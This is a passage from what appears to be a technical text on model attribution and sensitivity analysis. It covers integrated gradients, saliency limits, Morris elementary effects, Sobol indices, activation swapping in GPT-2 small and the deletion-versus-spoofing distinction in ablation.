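Let b be the replacement value for xᵢ, let d = xᵢ − b be the distance, and hold the other inputs fixed. The ablation effect is f(xᵢ) − f(b). By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

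f(xᵢ) − f(b) = d × (average slope between b and xᵢ).

Ancona and colleagues use this identity, with b = 0, to describe occlusion as the input times an average gradient. Slope times distance uses the slope at xᵢ instead of the average slope, so it equals occlusion exactly when the two slopes match. They always match if the function is linear in xᵢ over the whole step.

For a smooth function that is not linear, Taylor's theorem gives the size of the error:

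f(xᵢ) − f(b) = d f′(xᵢ) − ½ d² f″(ξ),

where ξ is some point between b and xᵢ. The second derivative f″ measures curvature, or how fast the slope changes. If the curvature is never larger than M over the step, the error is at most ½Md². It shrinks with the square of the distance, so halving the step cuts this limit to a quarter.

For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the slope is 6. With a baseline of 2.9, slope times distance estimates the ablation effect as 0.60, and the true effect is 0.59. With a baseline of 2, the estimate is 6 and the true effect is 5. With a baseline of 0, the estimate is 18, twice the true effect of 9. In the sine example, the curvature reaches 10,000, so at the steepest point the formula guarantees an error below 10% only for steps of up to 0.0002.

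The formula can fail in ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero almost everywhere and their slope changes abruptly at kinks. In the saturation example, a researcher who measured zero curvature at x = 2 might conclude that the estimate was accurate. But the step to 0 crosses the kink at x = 1, where the second derivative does not exist and the formula does not apply. Slope times distance is exact if the step crosses no kink; otherwise, the researcher also has to check the slopes on the far side.

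Some trained networks behave almost linearly. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features from inputs and compared the change in output with the sum of the scores that attribution methods gave those features. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, the correlation was close to its maximum for every method they tested and almost every size of set. The network behaved as if each word contributed independently of its context. For Inception V3, a much more complex image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of the change wrong. Ancona and colleagues also proved that the methods they tested, including one-at-a-time occlusion, correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only when the model behaves linearly.

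### Integrated gradients

If the slope at one point is a poor guide to a long step, an obvious repair is to average the slope along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed doing this along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x. Their integrated gradient for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, the computation adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line.

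In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. The method also works for the sine example. That function is a sum of separate terms, so the score for x₂ is the change in the sine term between baseline and input, which can't exceed 0.02.

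Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). For a function with only one input, the score therefore equals the ablation effect. With several inputs the two can differ, because ablation changes one input and holds the others fixed, whereas integrated gradients change all the inputs together.

Sundararajan and colleagues show how the choice of path affects the scores for the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller number, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. If the path changes x₁ first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit, and changing x₂ first gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each input ½. Ablation gives each input a score of 1, since setting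 either one to 0 reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer their own straight-line result to the Shapley value here, but they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

With this repair, the score no longer describes how the model behaves near the current input. At x = 2, the integrated gradient is 1, even though a small change in x has no effect. The score also depends on the baseline.

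### One map for two purposes

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show how the history of the path can obscure the present slope. Their function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), three inputs from the same linear region get these scores:

| Input | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ | Integrated gradients for x₁ and x₂ |
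|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ in every row, but x₂ gets the higher score in the first row. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is less surprising if one reads the scores as describing the whole path from (0, 0), since the slope is steeper for x₂ over the first two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5).

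They go on to prove that the conflict is general. They consider piecewise linear models and define two requirements for a saliency map, meaning a list of one score per input:

- Weak dependence, the local requirement: within one linear region, the scores depend only on that region's weights and constant term. They do not change as the input moves around inside the region.
- Completeness, in a looser sense than the one above: the scores and the input together are enough to recover the output, or, when there is a baseline, the scores and positions of both points are enough to recover the difference in output.

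No saliency map can satisfy both in general. The proof counts parameters. A linear region with D inputs has D weights and one constant, making D + 1 numbers, and the map has room for only D. Some pairs of different regions must therefore share a map. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both have a gradient of 2, and nobody who knows only that the gradient is 2 and the input is 3 can tell whether the output is 7 or 11. (Strictly, the count settles the matter only if the scores vary continuously with the parameters, which the proof does not state.)

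The conflict disappears for linear models when the map accounts for a difference from a baseline, because the constant term cancels. The same holds if the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region. The conflict also disappears for ReLU networks without constant terms, where the output equals the sum of each input times its slope.

Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by scoring the network's constants as well as its inputs. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input gets 0 and the outer constant gets 1. These scores add up to the output and correctly show that small changes in x don't affect it, but they don't show that setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

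### What a complete score reveals about local behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger result about methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline distribution. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone.

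They imagine a user who sees the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds as feature j varies within a distance δ of its present value. One description might be that the output rises with the feature, and the other that it falls. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take values beyond that small interval, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside it.
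2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either description inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition if the descriptions are themselves piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions, for any rule that the user applies to the scores,

(true negative rate) + (true positive rate) ≤ 1,

where each rate is the worst over all models that fit the description. Tossing a coin achieves a total of exactly 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

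The proof works by changing the function outside the interval until it has any chosen score. Three models, each with a single input, illustrate this. The baseline is 0 and the current input is 2, so every complete method gives a score of f(2) − f(0).

| Model | Score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |
| x up to 1, then 2 − x | 0 | −1 |

The first two models have the same score, but raising x increases one model's output and decreases the other's. The third scores zero even though its output responds to every small change in x. Bilodeau and colleagues mention an analysis of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem means that such a conclusion needs further evidence.

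The gradient gives the correct direction and rate of the local response for each of the three models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can reliably distinguish models that respond to a sufficiently small change from models that barely do. They also show that complete and linear methods fail at this even for tiny intervals, because their scores still depend on a distant baseline. How small the change must be depends on the model. In the sine example, the gradient is misleading even for a step of 0.01.

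#### Average cases and experiments

The theorem covers the worst case over a rich class of models, so it does not show that training often produces functions like the ones in the table. For an average case, Bilodeau and colleagues studied the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with n fixed at 2 or more and the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1.

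When n = 2, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If the baseline distribution has a mean of 0 and an average x² just over ½, the score is positive only when a is above about 2. The slope and the score therefore have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2, which has a probability of about 29%. This range depends on the baseline's mean. With a single baseline value of 0.8, the average of x² is 0.64, which meets the stated condition, but the signs disagree for only about 2% of models.

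They also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained their outputs on 20 test examples. To find the true local behaviour, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then asked whether the scores could predict two things:

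- whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did
- whether the output varied unusually strongly as the feature changed.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a slope to remain informative over the whole 10%.

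The poor result on the first question may be partly due to how they used the scores. They predicted that increasing a feature would raise the output if the feature's score was above a threshold. But a complete score includes the feature's distance from the baseline, which is negative when the feature is below the baseline. In the loan formula, an applicant who earns $20,000 has an income score of 2 × (2 − 4) = −4 relative to the average income of $40,000, although a higher income would improve her total. This may help explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since no feature can be below its minimum. The sign doesn't affect the results on the second question, because they ignored it there.

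They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect with a probability of at least 92% and would never report one that isn't there. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features can act together. For ten pixels, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

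### A network with known dynamics

It is hard to judge a sensitivity map when nobody knows what the slopes should be. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, got around this by training a network to imitate Lorenz-63, a chaotic system that began as a simplified model of convection in a fluid. Its state consists of three numbers that change according to

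dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Over time, the state traces a butterfly shape with two lobes, circling one before crossing to the other. The network had three hidden layers and learned from a long simulated run to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance on held-out data.

Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could compute the true derivative of each future variable with respect to each present one. They compared these derivatives, called the "tangent-linear model", with the network's saliency, here meaning its signed gradient. They also computed reference attributions by multiplying the true derivatives by the state, or by averaging them along a path from a baseline.

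Saliency was weak on the lobes and strongest in the region between them, near x = y = 0, where a small push can send the state to the other lobe. In that region, y mattered most, followed by x, and z mattered little. Simulations with the true equations showed the same pattern: small changes to x and y there produced large deviations later, while changes to z had little effect.

Multiplying the same gradients by the inputs gave low scores for x and y near x = y = 0 because the inputs were close to zero, even though the forecast was most sensitive to them there. Across the whole system, the correlation between saliency and methods of this type was between −0.08 and 0.02. Each family of methods agreed best with the reference built to match it. Correlations in magnitude were mostly between 0.86 and 0.99 for matched pairs and between 0.19 and 0.33 for mismatched ones.

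The network's slopes were more accurate in some regions than in others. For six of the seven methods, agreement with the matching reference was better where the true system stretched small differences much more in some directions than in others, which was mainly in the unstable region. The forecasts were somewhat worse there. On the stable lobes, errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well even if its slopes are wrong. Saliency is the exact derivative of the network, so a mismatch with the true equations is an error in what the network learned, not in the gradient.

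The same distinction matters for full-scale weather models. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Tian and colleagues on GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting. Its derivatives were numerically exact, but they overestimated the sensitivity to moisture about tenfold compared with those of a conventional physics-based model.

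## Sensitivity averaged over many inputs

A slope measured at one input may not describe the model anywhere else. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + x₂x₃,

where the three inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The slope is 1 for x₁, x₃ for x₂, and x₂ for x₃. At the origin these come to 1, 0 and 0, so a researcher who tested the model only there would conclude that x₁ is the only input that matters. Taking larger steps would not help, because x₂ has no effect of any size while x₃ is 0. At (0, 0, 2), however, raising x₂ by 1 raises the output by 2, which is twice the effect of raising x₁ by 1.

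Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, call this dependence on the chosen point a deficiency of local measures, and overcome it by averaging over the whole range of inputs to get a global measure. Averaging also helps with saturation. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2 but has a slope of 1 when x is below 1, which is 84% of the time if x follows a standard normal distribution.

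### Elementary effects

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap way to find the unimportant inputs of a model that has many of them. It uses the elementary effect, which for input xᵢ is

EEᵢ(x) = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x)] / Δ.

An elementary effect is a finite difference with a large step. Morris scaled each input to run from 0 to 1 and divided the range into a few levels. With four levels, the step Δ might be two thirds of the whole range. The researcher picks R random starting points and computes one elementary effect per input at each, which takes R(d + 1) runs for d inputs. With 10 starting points and 20 inputs, that is only 210 runs.

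Researchers summarise the elementary effects of each input in three ways:

- The mean, μ, is the average signed effect of raising the input.
- The mean absolute value, μ*, is the average size of the effect, whatever its direction.
- The standard deviation, σ, is how much the effect varies from one starting point to another.

In the example, the elementary effect of x₁ is always 1, and that of x₂ is x₃, whatever the step. If the inputs are standard normal, x₃ is negative as often as it is positive, so the mean effect μ of x₂ is 0. Like the slope at the origin, μ therefore fails to detect the influence of x₂. This kind of cancellation can lead to a misreading of an input's importance, according to *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014). The mean absolute value of the effect, about 0.80, and its standard deviation, 1, both detect the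 influence of x₂.

Morris's original method used μ and σ together, and Campolongo and colleagues later added μ*. A high σ can mean that the input's effect depends on other inputs, as it does here, or on the input's own value, as in the function x², where the slope is 2x. Elementary effects alone do not distinguish between these two explanations.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output instead of averaging slopes. If the inputs are independent, any function with finite variance can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on, where each term averages to zero over any of its inputs. The variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. In the example, the only nonzero terms are x₁ and x₂x₃. Each has a variance of 1, so the output has a variance of 2.

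The first-order index of an input is the share of variance that comes from its own term:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f).

It is the share of the variance that one would expect to eliminate by fixing xᵢ. The total index adds every term in which the input takes part:

STᵢ = E[Var(f | x₋ᵢ)] / Var(f),

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the other inputs. It is the share of the variance that one would expect to be left after fixing everything except xᵢ.

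The first-order and total indices of x₁ are both 1/2. The first-order index of x₂ is 0, because the average output is 0 for every value of x₂. Fixing x₂ at 0 still reduces the variance from 2 to 1, and fixing it at 2 increases the variance to 5. The remaining variance is 1 + x₂², which averages 2, so the expected reduction is 0. The total indices of x₂ and x₃ are both 1/2.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
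|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the origin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean elementary effect, μ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute elementary effect, μ* (normal inputs) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of elementary effects, σ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First-order index | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total indices add up to 3/2 because the variance of x₂x₃ counts toward the indices of both x₂ and x₃. Total indices add up to more than 1 whenever inputs interact, so they are not shares of the total variance. For a function with no interactions, such as the loan formula, an input's first-order and total indices are the same. Income accounts for 95% of the variance in loan scores, so both of its indices are 0.95.

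A researcher who wants to simplify a model by fixing some inputs needs the total index. If an input's total index is zero, fixing it at any value has practically no effect on the output. An input whose first-order index is zero can still affect the output, as x₂ does.

Both indices depend on the distribution of inputs as well as on the model. If x₃ had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the first-order index of x₂ would rise from 0 to 1/3 and its total index from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the function would be the same.

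### The total index as a perturbation test

The total index is also an average response size. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, give an equivalent formula that needs only pairs of runs:

STᵢ = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2 Var(f)),

where x′ is the same as x except that a new random draw replaces xᵢ. The perturbation is a swap of one ordinary value for another, and the response size is the squared change in output. The 2 is there because two independent draws of the same quantity differ, in mean square, by twice its variance. For x₂ in the example, the change in output is (x₂ − x₂′)x₃, with a mean square of 2, and dividing by 2 × 2 gives 1/2.

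In causal terms, the total index contrasts two randomly drawn values of the input, in a context where everything else is also drawn at random. Because the index is an average over these draws, it gives little information about any single case. An input may have a total index of 0.01 because it always has a slight effect, or because it has a very large effect in one case in a thousand.

Computing the total indices of d inputs from N sampled points takes N(d + 1) runs. For the image classifiers discussed earlier, that is more than 150,000 runs for every sampled image. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, backpropagation gives all the derivatives at a point with at most four to six times the computation of one run.

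### What the average squared slope guarantees

This difference in cost is why researchers would like to use slopes in place of total indices. The usual derivative-based measure is the average squared slope,

νᵢ = E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²].

Squaring prevents cancellation. In the example νᵢ is 1 for all three inputs, so it finds x₂.

Sobol and Kucherenko proved that νᵢ limits the total index. The argument is short. With the other inputs fixed, f is a function of xᵢ alone, and a function can vary only if it slopes somewhere. A result called the Poincaré inequality makes this exact: the variance is at most a constant C times the average squared slope, where C depends only on the distribution of xᵢ. Averaging over the other inputs and dividing by the variance of the output gives

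STᵢ ≤ C νᵢ / Var(f).

For a normal input, C is the input's variance, which is 1 for a standard normal. For an input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, C is 1/π², or about 0.10. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, note that no smaller constant would work for normal inputs. For x₁ + x₂x₃ with standard normal inputs, the bound for each input is 1/2, equal to its total index. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives another case where the bound equals the total index.

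If νᵢ is small enough, the inequality guarantees that the total index is small and the researcher can safely ignore the input, but a large νᵢ is compatible with any total index. For the function x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) from the previous section, with standard normal inputs, ν is 50 for x₂ and 1 for x₁, yet the total index of x₂ is 0.00005. The bound for x₂ is about 50, which is uninformative because the total index cannot exceed 1.

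Lamboni and colleagues found milder versions of the same problem in a standard test function with 20 inputs, to which they gave various distributions. Four of the inputs illustrate the range:

| Input | Average squared slope | Bound on total index | Estimated total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X13 | 18 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| X9 | 2,250 | 0.230 | 0.192 |
| X2 | 2,857 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| X3 | 31,653 | 7.981 | 0.165 |

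The bound correctly shows that X13 is unimportant. X2 has a steeper average slope than X9 but a much smaller total index, mainly because its values vary less. The constant C corrects for this, but the bound for X3 is still 48 times its total index. Kucherenko and Iooss conclude that the two measures reliably rank influential inputs similarly only when the model is linear or nearly linear.

They also consider derivative-based measures much more accurate than Morris's method, whose large step misses any feature of the function narrower than Δ. Derivative-based measures do estimate the slope more accurately, but a large step can work better for finding influential inputs. In the sine example, elementary effects with a step of 1 correctly rank x₂ far below x₁.

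The average slope does give a lower bound on the total index if the average is signed. Kucherenko and Song show that, for a normal input, the total index is at least the input's variance times the square of the average slope, divided by the output's variance. For x₁ in the first example, this bound is 1/2, which is again the exact value. For x₂ the bound is 0, because the positive and negative slopes cancel.

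The upper bound requires that the input's distribution satisfy the ordinary Poincaré inequality and that the function have no jumps. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) points out that some common distributions, including heavy-tailed ones, do not satisfy this inequality, so there is no constant to put in the formula. A classifier's raw scores normally change continuously, but its chosen label has a slope of zero everywhere except at the boundary between classes, so ν for the label would be 0 even for an input that fully determined it.

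### Dependent inputs

All of these results assume that the inputs are independent, which is rare in real data. Suppose that a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and that in the data the two are normal variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The two formulas for the total index no longer agree:

| Index | x₁ (used) | x₂ (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, Var(E[f given xᵢ]) / Var(f) | 1 | 0.81 |
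| Total, from the variance left when the other input is known | 0.19 | 0 |
| Total, from redrawing the input independently | 1 | 0 |

The first-order index assigns 81% of the variance to x₂, although changing x₂ never changes the output. Like observational Shapley values, it measures how much knowing x₂ helps predict the output. The total index in the second row understates the influence of x₁, at only 0.19, because x₂ already predicts most of the variation in x₁. When inputs are independent, an input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, but here it is smaller for both inputs.

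Only the third row measures causal influence, because redrawing an input independently is an intervention. Like interventional Shapley values, this index requires running the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Drawing the replacement from cases with a similar x₂ would avoid most of these combinations, but it would give 0.19 again.

### Swapping activations between prompts

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) apply the redrawing formula to components inside language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so it has 24 of these components, and each adds a vector to the residual stream.

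For each of 500 prompts, Guo and colleagues choose a donor prompt from the ten most similar ones, judged by how strongly the model prefers the right answer and by how much each layer contributes to the output. They then use activation patching to replace one component's vector at the last token with the donor's, and record the margin Y, which is the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. Their swap index is

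ST_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y)).

A second index, ST_zero, uses the same formula but replaces the vector with zeros. A cross-check replaces it with the component's average vector. All three have the same denominator, so they can be compared directly.

On factual recall, the first layer's MLP had the highest swap index, at 0.181, about four times that of the runner-up, the attention part of the tenth layer. In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor prompt was "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The swap moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place in the model's predictions to 95th. Yet a standard ranking by zero ablation put the same MLP only ninth of the 24 components. The table gives the indices from a rerun in which all three replacements used the same pairs of prompts (the values for zeros follow from the reported differences):

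| Component | Donor's vector | Average vector | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, MLP | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Tenth layer, attention | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

Guo and colleagues infer a component's role from whether ST_swap − ST_zero is positive or negative. If it is positive, the wrong content does more damage than no content, and they call the component a content-transport channel. If it is negative, removing the content does more damage, and they call the component a "substrate", meaning that later computation depends on it regardless of what it carries. The role depends on the task. The first MLP had a difference of +0.103 on factual recall but −0.122 on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name.

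#### How much the difference proves

Part of the difference arises because a swap involves two random vectors, the old one and the donor's, while a deletion involves only one. In x₁ + x₂x₃, setting x₂ to its mean of 0 changes the output by x₂x₃, which has a mean square of 1. Redrawing x₂ produces a change with a mean square of 2. The swap index is therefore twice the deletion index, even though both remove the same information.

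Guo and colleagues' own theory includes this factor. They split a component's vector into a part that varies with the prompt and a constant part. If C and N are the mean squared effects of these two parts on the margin, then to a first approximation

ST_swap = C / Var(Y) and ST_zero = (C + N) / (2 Var(Y)).

The difference is positive whenever C is larger than N. The theory also implies that the swap index is at most twice the zero index, but the measured ratio was 2.31 for the first MLP in the main experiment, about 4 for the tenth layer's attention in the rerun, and 5.37 for the first MLP of another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sampling error might explain the first ratio, but the others suggest that the approximation is poor for real components. Guo and colleagues confirmed the formulas only on artificial data built to satisfy the formulas' assumptions.

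The cross-check with average vectors supports the components' roles less than the paper claims, because it cannot show whether C is larger than N. The paper reports that ST_swap still exceeds the deletion index and takes this as confirmation. But replacing a vector with its average leaves the constant part in place, so by the same approximation the deletion index is C / (2 Var(Y)), and ST_swap exceeds it for any component whose content affects the margin.

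The gap between first and ninth place may also be partly due to how the rankings summarise the changes. When Guo and colleagues use zero ablation to rank components for pruning, they average the signed drop in the margin, so gains from deletion on some prompts cancel losses on others, as in Morris's μ. The swap index averages squared changes, so they don't cancel. When Guo and colleagues computed the squared index for average vectors, the first MLP again came first.

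A separate experiment gives better evidence that the first MLP carries content, since it compares swaps with other swaps. Facts have a subject and a relation, such as "is a citizen of". The MLP's swap index was 0.214 when the donor prompt differed in both, 0.172 when the two prompts shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation. The tenth layer's attention showed the reverse pattern, with its index falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject. Guo and colleagues infer that the early MLP carries information about the relation and the late attention information about the subject. But some of the swap's effect doesn't depend on content, since replacing the MLP's vector with random noise gave an index of 0.101, more than half the value for a matched donor.

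The activations of later components depend on those of earlier ones, so a swap can create a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce. Guo and colleagues prove that the resulting error is limited by how far the activations are from independence, and that matching donors does not remove it. Since a true total index cannot exceed 1, they treat any estimate above 1 as a warning and exclude that component, though an estimate below 1 can still be wrong. They excluded 3 of the 72 combinations of component and task, none of them in factual recall.

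They also tested the rankings by keeping only the highest-ranked components of GPT-2 small and setting the rest to zero at the last token. The intact model chose the right answer over the wrong one 91.2% of the time.

| Components kept | Accuracy, ranked by swap | Accuracy, ranked by zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% |

The swap ranking did clearly better with two components. With four or eight, it had no clear advantage in accuracy, but with eight it preserved more of the average margin (76% versus 64%).

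## Removing an input: what ablation measures

Researchers cannot simply delete an input from a trained network, so ablation always means replacing its value with a baseline. For input i and baseline b, the ablation effect is

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to b).

A very simple function shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Take f(x) = x at x = 5, and suppose that x follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2:

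| Measure | Result at x = 5 |
|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | 1 |
| Ablation effect, baseline 0 | 5 |
| Ablation effect, baseline equal to the mean | 0 |
| Average size of the effect when a random draw replaces x | 1.6 |

The output depends only on x, but mean ablation has no effect in this case because x already equals its mean. Across many cases, mean ablation would change the output by 1.6 on average, which would reveal the dependence.

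### What goes into the slot

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if this part outputs nothing? |
| Mean | the average over a dataset | What difference does this case's departure from the average make? |
| Resample | the value from another case, chosen at random | What happens if this part carries another case's content? |
| Counterfactual | the value from a matched case that lacks one detail | What difference does that detail make? |
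| Conditional | a random value that fits the other inputs | What does this input add to the others? |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without this part? |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation "total" if the replacement is independent of the current input and "partial" otherwise. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total, while counterfactual ablation is partial. One of the paper's tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), uses unfinished sentences about two people. For example, Mary and John visit a shop, Mary hands over an apple, and the sentence stops just before the recipient's name. GPT-2 small correctly supplies "John". The counterfactual prompt is the same sentence with different names, so the replacement still contains information about the original sentence's structure.

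Even a total ablation can leave information behind. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the dataset. Every IOI prompt is an English sentence that ends just before a name, and the replacement values preserve that shared structure. This is useful for studying the choice of name, but a component that only handles grammar will seem to have no effect.

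An average can also preserve information that ablation is meant to remove. Li and Janson average activations separately at each token position, but only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there would be that prompt's own activation. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Conditional ablation keeps the altered input realistic. For example, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced a pixel with a draw from the values that fit the surrounding patch. But as with the correlated inputs discussed earlier, the new value tends to be close to the old one. The problem is worse inside a network, where the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value. A conditional draw would barely change that value, so almost every neuron would look unimportant.

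### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing a component's value can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Only deletion, the loss of information about the current input, reflects what the component was contributing. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the model's other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

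Suppose, to adapt an example of theirs, that a component of an image classifier outputs 10 for a cat and 30 for a dog. The later layers subtract 20 to get the log-odds of "dog", and half the pictures are of dogs. The table gives the KL divergence from the original output to the ablated one, in bits:

| Replacement | Cat pictures | Dog pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006 | 28.9 | 14.4 |
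| Value from a random picture | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Mean, 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three replacements are independent of the picture, so they delete the same information. This deletion accounts for 1 bit of the increase in loss, because a classifier with no information about the picture would give each animal a probability of ½. The rest of the increase comes from spoofing, as when a 0 in the slot makes the classifier give "cat" a probability of almost 1 for every picture.

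Setting the component to its mean can also distort the output. If three quarters of the pictures are of cats, the mean is 15, and the classifier then gives "dog" a probability of only 0.7%. The average divergence is 1.8 bits. Setting the component to 18.9 instead gives "dog" a probability of 25%, the true share of dogs, and reduces the divergence to 0.8 bits.

### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage. For a component of a model M, Li and Janson define it as

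a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the original output, M(X, a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss, usually KL divergence.

No total ablation can have a lower average loss than replacement with the best constant. A random replacement that is independent of the input has a loss equal to the average loss of the constants it might take, which cannot be below the lowest of those losses. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above this minimum comes entirely from spoofing. The minimum may include some spoofing too, since a component that normally carries strong, exact information may have no neutral value.

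In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, follows the same procedure for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out data stops improving. It uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task, which rewards correct answers. Li and Janson instead compare the ablated model's output with the original model's, partly because a fragment of a model can sometimes answer more accurately than the whole model.

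They tested the method on all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task:

| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the median component's loss under zero ablation and 67% under mean ablation. They take the high correlation in the last row as support for optimal ablation, because a well-matched counterfactual prompt also reduces spoofing. The correlation shows that two methods with a similar aim agree, but there is no independent record of what each component contributes against which to check either method.

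The choice of ablation also affects where a fact seems to enter the computation. In causal tracing, researchers remove the information about a prompt's subject, restore a few activations, and record how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. Li and Janson restored five consecutive attention layers at a time at the last token in GPT-2 XL. When they removed the subject with random noise, the most effective group of layers recovered 20.2% of the probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, so the effect looked much more concentrated.

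However, a fitted constant may make the ablated model look better than it should. The constant contains no information about the individual prompt, but it can contain information about the task, such as the share of dogs in the example above. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may also activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task, and a component could then look dispensable because one of these had replaced it. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

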